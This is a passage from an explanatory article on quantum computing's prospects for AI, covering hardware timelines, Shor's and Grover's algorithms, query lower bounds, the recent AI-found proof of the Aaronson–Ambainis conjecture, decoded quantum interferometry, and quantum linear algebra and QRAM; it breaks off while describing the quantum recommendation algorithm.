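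Governments have started to check the companies' claims. The US defence research agency DARPA runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to assess whether any approach can produce a machine by 2033 whose computations are worth more than they cost. This is a stricter test than most roadmaps use, because a machine can be fault-tolerant and still not be worth running. DARPA's reviewers first examine a company's concept, then its research plan, and finally its hardware. In November 2025 DARPA announced that eleven companies had reached the second stage, which means the reviewers found their concepts plausible, not that they forecast success by 2033. The US Department of Energy has also named eight scientific problems on which to judge the first fault-tolerant machines.

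The quantum executives whom S&P Global interviewed claim that their products already deliver value in optimisation and simulation. But they are selling these products, and S&P Global cites no practical task on which a quantum computer beat the best classical method. In its survey of corporate IT managers, 67 percent expected material business value within three years, which is better evidence of buyers' enthusiasm than of the state of the hardware.

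Dan Olds gave a more sober assessment in The Register after a supercomputing conference in November 2026, summarised in El Balad's *الحوسبة الكمومية تحتاج خمس سنوات على الأقل للتفوق على الحواسيب الفائقة*. He thinks quantum computers are at least five years away from doing work that today's supercomputers can't do better. Basic scientific modelling would need 100 to 500 logical qubits, and commercial applications would need thousands. He estimates that surface codes need at least 500 physical qubits per logical qubit, so a machine with 300 logical qubits would need at least 150,000 physical ones. It would probably also need its own building and megawatts of power. Newer codes might cut the ratio to between 10 and 50, but they need connections between distant qubits, which a software update can't add to existing machines.

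Wiring is another obstacle, and the threshold theorem does not address it. In many designs every qubit has its own wire running from room temperature into a refrigerator near absolute zero, and each wire lets in heat. HRL Laboratories, which IBM agreed to buy in July 2026, moved the control electronics for its silicon qubits inside the refrigerator and connected them with a superconducting ribbon.

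Surveys of specialists give wider ranges than the roadmaps. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts how likely it was that a quantum computer would be able to break a common form of encryption in a day or less. On average, the experts put the chance of this happening within ten years at between a fifth and a third, depending on how one reads the probability bands they chose. Code-breaking is harder than some scientific uses, so a useful machine could come earlier. The same experts would probably give higher numbers now, because the survey predates the results from Harvard and Quantinuum and further cuts in the estimated size of a code-breaking machine.

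## Where do quantum speedups come from, and what rules them out?

Even a perfect quantum computer would only help with problems for which somebody has found a fast quantum algorithm. Shor's factoring algorithm is vastly faster than any known classical method because it exploits a hidden pattern in the problem. Grover's search works on any list, even one with no pattern, but gives a much smaller speedup. Theorists have proved that for yes-or-no questions about random data, no quantum algorithm can use exponentially fewer queries than the best classical one. Most AI data and problems are not random, though, so it matters which kinds of pattern a quantum computer can exploit.

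### Factoring by finding a period

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a question about a repeating sequence. To factor 15, pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Take the powers of 7, starting with $7^0$, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on, so the sequence has a period of 4. This means that $7^4-1$ is a multiple of 15. It also equals $(7^2-1)(7^2+1)$, or $48 \times 50$. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15 on its own, so each must share a factor with 15. Those factors are 3 and 5, and a classical computer can find them almost instantly. (If the period is odd, or one of the two brackets is itself a multiple of the number, the user starts again with something other than 7.)

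Finding the period is the only hard part for a classical computer. The numbers used in cryptography often have more than 600 digits, and the period can have nearly as many, so nobody could list the remainders until they repeat.

A quantum computer calculates the remainders in superposition. Suppose a four-qubit register holds every $x$ from 0 to 15 with equal amplitude, and the machine writes the remainder of $7^x$ into a second register. If it then measures the second register and gets 13, the first register keeps only the values of $x$ that give 13, which are 3, 7, 11 and 15, each with amplitude 1/2. The spacing between these values is the period, four, but measuring the first register now would return just one of them. Another run would probably give a different remainder, and its value of $x$ would then not differ from the first by a multiple of four.

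The machine instead applies the quantum Fourier transform, which gives each possible result $k$ a new amplitude. To calculate this amplitude, take the old amplitude of each $x$, turn it through $kx/16$ of a full circle in the complex plane, add everything up and divide by 4. From one surviving $x$ to the next, the angle grows by $k/4$ of a circle. Leaving out a common factor, the four contributions are:

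| Result $k$ | Contributions | Sum | Probability of each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | $1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1$ | 4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | $1,\ i,\ -1,\ -i$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | $1,\ -1,\ 1,\ -1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | $1,\ -i,\ -1,\ i$ | 0 | 0 |

The contributions cancel unless $k$ is a multiple of 4. If the remainder in the second register were different, the surviving values of $x$ would start at another number. This would turn all four contributions by the same angle, so the probabilities depend on the period but not on the random starting point.

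The final measurement returns 0, 4, 8 or 12 with equal probability. Dividing by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and in two of the four cases the denominator is the period, 4. A result of 8 wrongly suggests a period of 2. The user can quickly rule that out, because $7^2$ leaves a remainder of 4 rather than 1, and then run the circuit again.

The number 15 is unusually easy because its period divides 16 exactly. For 21, the powers of 2 leave remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 11 before repeating, so the period is 6. Because 6 doesn't divide any power of two, the cancellation is incomplete. With 512 values of $x$, the results cluster around multiples of 512/6, and a typical result is 85. The simplest fraction close to 85/512 is 1/6, whose denominator is the period. Half the period is 3, and $2^3-1=7$ and $2^3+1=9$ share the factors 7 and 3 with 21.

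Shor adapted this from an algorithm by Daniel Simon, as Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Algorithms Conquer a New Kind of Problem* (2022) recounts. In Simon's problem, each output of a function of $n$ bits comes from exactly two inputs, which always differ by the same hidden pattern of bit flips. To find the pattern, a classical computer needs to find two inputs with the same output, which takes about $2^{n/2}$ queries, whereas Simon's algorithm needs only about $n$. For 100 bits, that is roughly a hundred queries instead of $10^{15}$. This gap has been proved, but Shor's speedup is less certain because it is relative to the best known classical factoring method, and nobody has proved that a fast classical method doesn't exist.

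### Searching without a pattern

Grover's algorithm searches an unordered list for one marked item. In a list of four items, every amplitude starts at 1/2. A query flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, so the four become $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, with an average of 1/4. The algorithm then reflects every amplitude about this average. The unmarked amplitudes move from 1/4 above the average to 1/4 below it, at 0, while the marked one moves from 3/4 below to 3/4 above, at 1. A measurement then finds the marked item with certainty after a single query.

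Longer lists need more rounds. One can picture the state as an arrow, which lies flat if a measurement is certain to miss the marked item and points straight up if it is certain to find it. With $n$ items, the arrow starts at a small angle $\theta$ above the horizontal, where $\sin\theta = 1/\sqrt n$. Each round consists of one query and one reflection, and turns the arrow upwards by $2\theta$. After $k$ rounds, the probability of finding the item is

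$$\sin^2\big((2k+1)\,\theta\big)$$

For a trillion ($10^{12}$) items, $\theta$ is a millionth of a radian. The arrow has to turn through a quarter circle, or about 1.57 radians, which takes about 785,000 rounds. A classical search would check half a trillion items on average. The user also has to know when to stop, because after about 1.57 million rounds the arrow is almost flat again and the machine will almost certainly return a wrong item.

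This large saving in queries may not save any time. Suppose each query takes a millisecond on an error-corrected quantum computer, while a classical processor checks a billion items per second. Grover's algorithm takes 13 minutes and the classical search about 8. The classical user can also split the list among a thousand processors and finish a thousand times faster. Splitting it among a thousand quantum computers makes Grover's algorithm only about 32 times faster, because the number of queries each computer needs shrinks only with the square root of its share of the list.

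### Why search can't do better

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unordered list with substantially fewer queries than Grover's. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts unordered search with the problems of Simon and Shor, where the input has a pattern.

The proof starts with any search algorithm running on a list of $n$ items, none of them marked. At each query, every item has some probability that a measurement would find the algorithm querying it. These probabilities add up to 1 for each query, and therefore to $T$ over $T$ queries, so at least one item's total is no more than $T/n$. The next step is to mark that item without changing the algorithm.

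The mark affects the computation only through the amplitude with which the algorithm looks at the item, and amplitudes are the square roots of probabilities. The effect is largest if the algorithm spreads its attention evenly over time, giving the item a probability of $1/n$ at each query and an amplitude of $1/\sqrt n$. Flipping the sign of that amplitude moves the state by $2/\sqrt n$. After $T$ queries, the state has moved by at most

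$$\frac{2T}{\sqrt n}$$

With a trillion items and 1,000 queries, this is 0.002, much too small for a measurement to detect reliably. The algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt n$ queries before the marked and unmarked lists lead to clearly different results. The quantum advantage in search comes entirely from that square root, since a classical algorithm would have looked at the item with probability at most $T/n$ and so needs on the order of $n$ queries.

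### Questions with an answer for every input

Other questions about an unstructured list might allow a larger gain, but Robert Beals and four colleagues proved in 1998 that the gain is limited for every yes-or-no function that has a definite answer on all possible inputs. If a quantum algorithm needs $Q$ queries, a classical one needs at most about $Q^6$. According to Microsoft (2020), its researcher Robin Kothari and three colleagues have since lowered the limit to about $Q^4$, which is the best possible. Ignoring constant factors, a function that takes 10 quantum queries takes at most 10,000 classical ones.

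The argument by Beals and colleagues turns a quantum algorithm into a polynomial. Call the bits of the input $x_1, x_2$ and so on. A query multiplies some amplitudes by $1-2x_i$, which is $1$ if the bit is 0 and $-1$ if it is 1. Each query therefore raises the degree of the amplitudes, as polynomials in the input bits, by at most one. Squaring them to get probabilities doubles the degree, so after $T$ queries the probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. In Deutsch's problem, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two values of the function, one query gives

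$$p = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

This polynomial has degree 2, as expected, and equals 0 if the two values agree and 1 if they differ. Such polynomials must stay between 0 and 1 on every input, which severely limits the functions that those of low degree can represent.

The limit doesn't apply to Simon's problem because the problem has no answer for most functions. The algorithm works only if the function is guaranteed to have the hidden pattern, and inputs with this kind of pattern are extremely rare. For example, only 1,024 of the roughly $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits repeat every ten bits.

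### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

This leaves a large gap between problems that have an answer for every input and problems whose promise hardly any input satisfies. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential savings in queries are possible only for problems close to the second kind. In November 2026, David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence posted a proof that an AI system had found. The proof-verification program Lean has verified the steps.

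As Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, explains, the conjecture is about polynomials and doesn't mention quantum computers. It concerns the influence of each input bit, meaning how strongly the polynomial's value depends on it:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X)-p(X^i))^2\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random input, $X^i$ is the same input with bit $i$ flipped, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. In Deutsch's problem, flipping either bit always changes $p$ from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so both bits have influence 1.

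The conjecture says that a polynomial with values between 0 and 1 must have at least one reasonably influential bit, unless it has a high degree or hardly varies. If its degree is at most $d$ and its variance is at least $v$, Turturean proves that some bit has influence at least

$$\left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^7$$

Both exceptions are necessary. The average of a million bits has degree 1, but each bit has an influence of only one in a trillion. The variance is also tiny, because the average of random bits is almost always close to a half, so an algorithm could estimate it without reading any of the bits. A majority vote among a million and one bits does vary, since it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but each bit decides the outcome on fewer than one in a thousand inputs. The majority vote has a high degree, so no quantum algorithm can calculate it in a few queries.

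Before Turturean's proof, the best general bound on influence shrank exponentially as the degree rose. An earlier attempted proof, from 2019, was wrong.

The proof relies on certificates, which are sets of input bits that settle the answer on their own. If the question is whether all the bits are 1, a single 0 is a certificate for "no", but a certificate for "yes" must include every bit. Every "yes" certificate must conflict with every "no" certificate in at least one bit, because otherwise some input would contain both and have two answers. So if the certificates are small, some bits must appear in many of them.

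Turturean uses fractional certificates, which give each bit a weight. Earlier work had shown that polynomials of degree $d$ have certificates whose total weight is at most a constant times $d^2$. The main new step shows that when certificates have low total weight, some bit must be influential, which is stronger than showing that some bit appears often. As far as Blanc and colleagues know, this was new even for ordinary certificates. The argument applies to yes-or-no functions, so Turturean sets a threshold at every level between the polynomial's lowest and highest values, counts values above it as yes, and adds up the results.

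### From an influential bit to a classical simulation

An influential bit is useful for a classical computer to query. The simulation assumes the classical computer knows the quantum algorithm and can calculate its polynomial $p$, but has not seen the input. The computer queries the most influential bit, substitutes the answer into $p$, and repeats. Once the remaining polynomial barely varies, the computer stops and returns the polynomial's average value to estimate the probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes.

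Suppose the estimate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. It is safe to stop once the variance is at most $\varepsilon^2\delta/2$, because the value is then within $\varepsilon$ of the average on all but a fraction $\delta/2$ of the remaining inputs. Until then, Turturean's theorem with $d=2T$ guarantees a bit with influence greater than $(\varepsilon^2\delta/4T)^7$.

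The influences of all bits together start at no more than $2T$, and each query lowers their sum, on average, by the influence of the bit it reads. The average number of queries is therefore at most $2T$ divided by that minimum influence. Allowing $2/\delta$ times the average ensures that at most another share $\delta/2$ of inputs takes too long. The total is

$$\frac{4T}{\delta}\left(\frac{4T}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)^7 = (4T)^8\,\varepsilon^{-14}\,\delta^{-8}$$

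For a quantum algorithm that makes 10 queries, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, this is $40^8 \times 10^{14} \times 10^8$, or about $7 \times 10^{34}$ classical queries, which would take two billion billion years at a billion queries per second. If the input is shorter than $7 \times 10^{34}$ bits, a classical computer could read all of it with fewer queries, and all the data ever stored is much shorter than that. So in this example the theorem places no practical limit on the quantum advantage.

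The bound does exclude exponential growth. At 1,000 quantum queries, it allows about $7 \times 10^{50}$ classical queries. If the number of classical queries doubled with every additional quantum query, it would be about $10^{301}$.

A few days after Turturean's result, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) obtained a much smaller bound for a related task in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They consider a yes-or-no function that is defined on a share $\delta$ of all inputs, and allow the classical computer to be wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of those. If the quantum algorithm needs $Q$ queries, on the order of $Q^6/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ classical queries are enough. With 10 quantum queries and both shares at 0.1, that is ten billion times a constant. The tasks differ, so this number is not strictly comparable with Turturean's, but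 given the gap, his exponents are probably much larger than necessary. He says the best exponents are unknown.

The theorem still allows large gains, so it doesn't yet make quantum computing's contribution to AI easy to predict. Even a fourth-power speedup would be enormous if it applied to a computationally intensive step of AI development and the overheads didn't cancel it out.

### Speedups that the theorem allows

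Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that the theorem rules out a kind of speedup that most experts never expected to exist, and that it doesn't affect quantum supremacy or how people build quantum computers.

The theorem also applies only to the number of queries, not to total running time, as Swayne (2026) stresses in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The classical simulation has to find the most influential bit of a polynomial that may have an astronomical number of terms, and the query model doesn't count this work. A quantum computer could therefore be exponentially faster in time on a problem where it saves few queries. Factoring is an example in a sense, since the input is one short number that any computer can read in full.

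Turturean's proof also covers random inputs other than fair coin tosses. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, had already shown that the conjecture is equivalent to versions in which each bit is 1 with some other fixed probability, or in which the share of 1s is fixed. But photographs and sentences don't look like any of these random inputs. They make up a tiny fraction of all possible bit strings, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

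This leaves room for quantum speedups on real data but gives no reason to expect them. The known exponential speedups need exact mathematical patterns, such as a sequence that repeats perfectly, while the patterns in language and images are statistical and full of exceptions. Even exact structure is often not enough. The lattice problems behind new encryption standards are highly structured, yet Blanc and colleagues note that decades of effort have not produced an efficient quantum algorithm for them.

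Search problems, which ask for an answer longer than yes or no, are a further exception. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found one that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer, even though the function they query is completely random. The task is to find a codeword, a sequence of symbols that satisfies the rules of an error-correcting code, for which the random function returns 1 on every symbol. Many codewords qualify and a proposed answer is easy to check, but a classical computer needs exponentially many queries to find one. The speedup still depends on structure, which comes from the code instead of the random function. Quanta Magazine called the problem a fundamentally new kind for quantum computers, and reported that it was unclear whether others would follow.

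### Decoded quantum interferometry

Stephen Jordan, Noah Shutty and colleagues, mostly at Google, published a promising follow-up called decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) in *Nature* in 2025. It also gets its advantage from an error-correcting code, but it applies to optimisation problems in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

DQI does best at a kind of curve fitting in which all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number $p$. Each of $p-1$ points has a list of acceptable values, about half of all possible values. The task is to find a polynomial with $p/10$ coefficients that takes an acceptable value at as many points as possible. A random polynomial does so at about half of them. The best fast classical method known when the paper appeared picks $p/10$ points, chooses an acceptable value at each and calculates the polynomial that passes through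 them. This guarantees success at about 10 percent of the points, and chance adds about half of the rest, for a total of about 55 percent. DQI reaches about 72 percent.

DQI does this by giving better polynomials larger amplitudes. The machine first prepares a superposition of error patterns, as if noise had corrupted up to $p/20$ symbols of a message, and calculates the syndrome of each pattern. It must then erase its record of the patterns, or they won't interfere. To do so, it has to work out each pattern from its syndrome, using a classical decoder run in superposition. A quantum Fourier transform then turns the syndromes into a superposition of polynomials with the desired amplitudes. For this problem the code is a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that protects CDs and QR codes from scratches, and fast decoders for it have existed for decades.

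The advantage is in running time over known classical algorithms, so a better classical algorithm could remove it. DQI has fared worse on problems without this algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues built a large example with sparse constraints on which DQI beat general-purpose classical methods such as simulated annealing, but they also found that a classical program tailored to the example beat DQI. Also in 2025, Eric Anschuetz, David Gamarnik and Jonathan Lu gave theoretical evidence that DQI has no advantage on typical random problems of this kind, and showed that a classical method does better on a related set. Ojas Parekh studied the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, and proved that a classical computer can efficiently find the exact optimum wherever DQI has a meaningful guarantee.

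### What patterns do the tasks of AI have?

AI developers do search through many candidates for ones that a computer can verify, such as a correct proof or a working program. Suppose that a language model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts. Amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's algorithm, could succeed in about 79 rounds. But each round would run the whole model forwards and backwards in superposition on error-corrected qubits, and the rounds have to happen one after another, whereas a classical data centre can make the 10,000 attempts at the same time. The model has also already learned which attempts are likely to work, so the search is far from unstructured, and improving the model may well take fewer resources than amplifying a weak one.

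Classical algorithms can also improve by exploiting patterns that Grover's algorithm ignores. The 3SAT problem is to choose true or false for each of $n$ variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Applying Grover's algorithm to all $2^n$ choices takes about $2^{n/2}$ queries. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) reports that an OpenAI model has found a classical algorithm whose running time grows roughly like $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$. If this is right, the classical algorithm eventually becomes faster than this use of Grover's algorithm. If the formula is taken literally, this happens at about 4,100 variables, where either method would need more than $10^{600}$ steps. It therefore makes no practical difference, but the example shows that a quantum speedup over brute force may not be a speedup over the best classical algorithm.

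Training a neural network is an optimisation problem with billions of parameters. Nobody has found anything in it like a hidden period or a code with a fast decoder. The training data determine how the model's errors depend on the parameters, and there is no obvious reason for that dependence to follow an exact algebraic rule.

Sampling seems a more natural fit for quantum computers, because every measurement is a sample from a probability distribution, but faster sampling would speed up language models very little. A language model samples when it chooses its next word, and once it has calculated the probabilities, a classical computer can make that choice in almost no time. Some other AI methods sample by taking a long random walk through possible configurations, and quantum versions of these walks can in some cases reduce the number of steps to about its square root.

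Most large models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In 2005 Jordan published a quantum algorithm that estimates this gradient far faster than a classical method that nobody uses to train large models. The quantum algorithm needs a single query to the function, whereas a classical computer that can only evaluate the function needs at least one more query than there are parameters, which is over a trillion queries for a model with a trillion parameters. AI developers know the formula they are differentiating, and backpropagation, the standard classical method, uses it to calculate the whole gradient with only a few times as much computation as one evaluation.

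Reducing the number of gradient steps also looks hard. In 2020 Ankit Garg, Robin Kothari and two colleagues studied convex functions, which have a single valley, and allowed them to have sharp kinks. They proved that when there are very many parameters, no quantum algorithm can find the minimum of every such function with substantially fewer queries than gradient descent. The functions minimized in training neural networks are not convex and could have useful structure that these worst cases lack, but nobody has found any that gives a large quantum speedup. A quantum computer might still make each step faster, mainly by speeding up the linear algebra that makes up most of the computation.

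## Can quantum computers speed up the linear algebra behind machine learning?

The linear algebra in neural networks is mainly multiplying long lists of numbers by large matrices. Older machine learning methods such as regression work by solving systems of linear equations. In 2008 three researchers found a quantum algorithm that can, under certain conditions, process $N$ equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Many proposals for exponentially faster machine learning followed. Most of the proposed speedups have since shrunk, either because a classical algorithm does nearly as well or because the quantum computer has no efficient way to access the data. In October 2026 a team at JPMorganChase proved that quantum computers keep a large advantage for some matrices, but only in the number of queries, and those queries need a memory that nobody knows how to build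 cheaply at scale.

### Solving equations with amplitudes

Solving a linear system means finding a vector $x$ that satisfies $Ax=b$, given the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes an algorithm that stores the $N$ entries of $b$ as the amplitudes of about $\log_2 N$ qubits.

A symmetric matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Any other matrix can be placed inside a symmetric one twice its size. One way to solve the equations is to write $b$ as a sum of eigenvectors and divide each one by its eigenvalue. Classical programs rarely do this for large matrices, because finding all the eigenvectors takes too long. The quantum algorithm does it without the user learning the eigenvectors.

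A system of two equations is enough to show the steps:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3/4 & 1/4\\ 1/4 & 3/4\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=(1,0)$$

The eigenvectors are $u_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1, and $u_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1/2. The vector $b$ contains equal parts of both.

1. The machine prepares a qubit with the amplitudes $(1,0)$.
2. It applies the operation $e^{iAt}$, which turns the amplitude of each eigenvector at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, for a superposition of times $t$. If $u_1$ makes half a turn per unit of time, $u_2$ makes a quarter turn. At times 0, 1, 2 and 3 the part along $u_1$ therefore picks up the factors $1, -1, 1, -1$, and the part along $u_2$ picks up $1, i, -1, -i$. These are repeating sequences like those in Shor's algorithm, and a quantum Fourier transform, run backwards, converts them into the numbers 2 and 1 in a second register. Each eigenvector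 now has a label proportional to its eigenvalue. This step is called phase estimation.
3. The machine rotates one more qubit by an angle that depends on the label, so that its amplitude for reading 1 is 1/2 alongside $u_1$ and 1 alongside $u_2$. Then it undoes phase estimation to erase the labels, and measures the extra qubit. With probability 5/8 the result is 1, which leaves $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the ratio 1 to 2, as division by the eigenvalues requires. Otherwise the machine starts again.
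4. The remaining qubit has the amplitudes $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. The true solution is $(3/2,-1/2)$, which points in the same direction.

Measuring this qubit returns the first position 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. The user doesn't see the numbers 3/2 and −1/2, or that one of them is negative. *Quantum algorithms* (2015), a review of the field, says the algorithm solves the equations "in a peculiarly quantum sense", since it starts with one quantum state and produces another.

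The running time is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\log(N)\,s^2\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $s$ is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and the tilde hides factors that grow more slowly. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs. It appears twice because small eigenvalues cause trouble twice. A small error in a small eigenvalue becomes a large error when the machine divides by it, so phase estimation has to run for a time of about $\kappa/\varepsilon$. The extra qubit may also read 1 as rarely as once in $\kappa^2$ attempts, which amplitude amplification reduces to about $\kappa$ rounds.

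A good classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about $Ns\sqrt\kappa\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps if all the eigenvalues are positive. The quantum algorithm's running time grows exponentially more slowly with $N$, but faster with $\kappa$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, later reduced the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon$ to a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. That improvement applies to preparing the state, but estimating a number from the state still takes a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

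There is good evidence that no classical algorithm can match this speed in every case. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation, including Shor's algorithm, as a system of equations with only a few nonzero entries per row. A classical algorithm that was always as fast could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently. But the equations this produces are very artificial, so we can infer little from them about the ones that come up in machine learning.

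### The fine print

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, a short essay that *Nature Physics* published as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions for an exponential speedup:

- The machine must be able to load $b$ quickly. This is hard if a few entries are much larger than the rest. If $b$ had a single 1 in an unknown place, loading it quickly would amount to searching a list faster than Grover's algorithm, which is impossible. The memory can get round this by also storing partial sums of the squared entries.
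- It must be able to apply $e^{iAt}$ quickly, which usually requires a sparse matrix, meaning one with few nonzero entries per row, and fast access to them.
- The condition number must be small. If $\kappa$ grows like a power of $N$, the exponential speedup disappears.
- The user must be satisfied with limited information about $x$, such as the position of a very large entry or the overlap of $x$ with a fixed vector.

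To see how much the first and last conditions matter, take a billion equations with ten nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 10 and an error of 1 percent. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give:

| Computation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Quantum algorithm, if access to the data is free, up to one measurement | 30 million |
| Conjugate gradients, for all of $x$ | 150 billion |
| Loading $b$ into the quantum computer, about ten times | 10 billion |
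| Quantum algorithm, repeated a billion times to read all of $x$ | 30 million billion |

Loading the data cuts the 5,000-fold advantage suggested by the first two rows to about fifteen-fold. Preparing an arbitrary state with $N$ amplitudes takes on the order of $N$ gates, according to a review by Zhang, Rattew and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Qubits*, and amplitude amplification has to prepare $b$ again in every round. Loading therefore takes over 300 times as many steps as the rest of the algorithm. Error-corrected quantum gates will also be slower than classical operations by much more than a factor of fifteen. Extra qubits allow many gates to run at the same time, and some circuits need only about $\sqrt N$ of the resource-intensive T gates, but the total number of gates stays proportional to $N$.

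Reading out the whole solution is worse, taking at least a billion runs, or about 200,000 times as many steps as the classical method. Machine learning doesn't always require the whole solution. In regression, $x$ contains the fitted weights, and the prediction for a new example is a single number, the overlap of $x$ with that example. But the quantum user has to run the algorithm again for each prediction, while the classical user computes the weights once and reuses them.

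When Aaronson wrote his essay, he knew of one attempt to meet all four conditions in a real application. David Clader, Bryan Jacobs and Chad Sprouse had proposed using the algorithm to calculate how electromagnetic waves, such as radar, scatter off an object with a smooth shape. The quantum computer can calculate the entries of $A$ and $b$ from the shape instead of loading them, and the user needs only a few numbers from the solution. But the three researchers couldn't rule out a classical method that would be nearly as fast on the same restricted problem. Machine learning is further from meeting the conditions, because its data come from the world and rarely follow a formula.

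### Quantum memory

Most proposals that do use stored data assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which holds ordinary numbers but accepts a superposition of addresses. Given address $i$ and a blank register, it writes the stored value $x_i$ into the register, and does this for every address in the superposition at once.

Classical memory can be pictured as a binary tree. The first bit of the address sends the request left or right, the second bit does the same one level down, and so on. With a billion cells, a request passes through only about 30 switches. A quantum request may be a superposition of all the addresses, so all of the roughly one billion switches must be ready to respond. The control system can't check which switches the request needs, because checking would be a measurement and would destroy the superposition. If each switch needs a laser pulse, a control signal or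 a round of error correction, every request takes a number of operations proportional to the size of the memory.

In the example with a billion equations, the matrix has ten billion nonzero entries and the algorithm queries it about a million times. With a memory of this kind, those queries take $10^{16}$ operations in total, compared with about $1.5\times10^{11}$ to solve the whole problem classically. The quantum computer may still finish quickly, because the operations within one query can run in parallel. But that requires billions of controllers, so it should be compared with a classical computer that has as many processors.

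Jaques and Rattew made this comparison rigorous in *QRAM* (2023). Many tasks in quantum linear algebra amount to applying a polynomial in the matrix $A$ to a vector. For a polynomial of degree $k$, a quantum algorithm generally needs on the order of $k$ memory requests, and a classical one needs about $k$ multiplications of a vector by $A$. If the classical computer has one processor per stored number, each multiplication takes roughly as long as a memory request, so the quantum advantage disappears. They found one exception, for sparse matrices in a model that limits wiring but lets signals travel instantly, and they consider this the least realistic of their models.

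The argument doesn't apply to a "passive" memory, in which the hardware routes a signal without outside control or energy. But a passive memory can't correct its own errors, so its parts would have to be almost free of noise. It would also have to exchange data with the error-corrected qubits in the rest of the computer. Jaques and Rattew examined every proposal they could find and concluded that each falls short in at least one respect.

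More recent work has not changed this picture much. The best-known design, the bucket brigade, is a tree of quantum switches that limits how far errors spread. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) reports a working version on a device made at Zhejiang University, so the principle is sound, but the dispute is about the resources needed at large sizes. *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026) proposes light protection against the most common hardware errors, because full error correction would multiply the hardware, which already grows with the size of the memory. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) describes a way to combine multiple requests to a noisy memory into one reliable request. The method needs few requests, but it assumes that somebody can build an efficient noisy memory.

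Small quantum memories are useful even when all their overhead is counted. Designers of factoring and chemistry algorithms already plan to use look-up tables of about $2^{15}$ to $2^{25}$ bits to save arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up about $2^{44}$ bits. Jaques and Rattew think their objections may not matter much at around $2^{20}$ bits but cannot be ignored at the scale of machine learning. Another option is to avoid storing the data at all. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* with quantum oracle sketching, which uses each data sample once and then discards it.

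### The recommendation algorithm

Even if quantum memory were practical, a classical computer with similarly easy access to the data might do just as well. Aaronson gave an early example, using a quantum algorithm that Lloyd and two colleagues published in 2013. The algorithm decides which of two clusters a data point belongs to in about $\log(mn)/\varepsilon$ steps, for $m$ points with $n$ entries each. A simple way of loading the data works only if no entries are much larger than the rest, but in that case a classical computer can get the answer in about $\log(mn)/\varepsilon^2$ steps by sampling entries at random.

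For a while, one algorithm seemed to escape this problem. In *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, Kerenidis and Prakash (2016) considered a shop or streaming service with about 100 million users and a million products. Its data form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each product, and most of the entries are unknown. They assumed that users fall into a small number of types, $k$, so a matrix of rank $k$, built from only $k$ basic patterns, approximates the full matrix well.

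Classical systems reconstructed this approximation and then needed about $nk$ steps per recommendation, or 100 million if there are 100 types. Kerenidis and Prakash noticed that a system can recommend a product by picking one at random from the user's row, with high-scoring products more likely to come up, without reconstructing the whole approximation or even that full row. A quantum measurement can make this random pick. The number of steps in their algorithm grows with a power of $k$ but only with the logarithm of the numbers of users and products.

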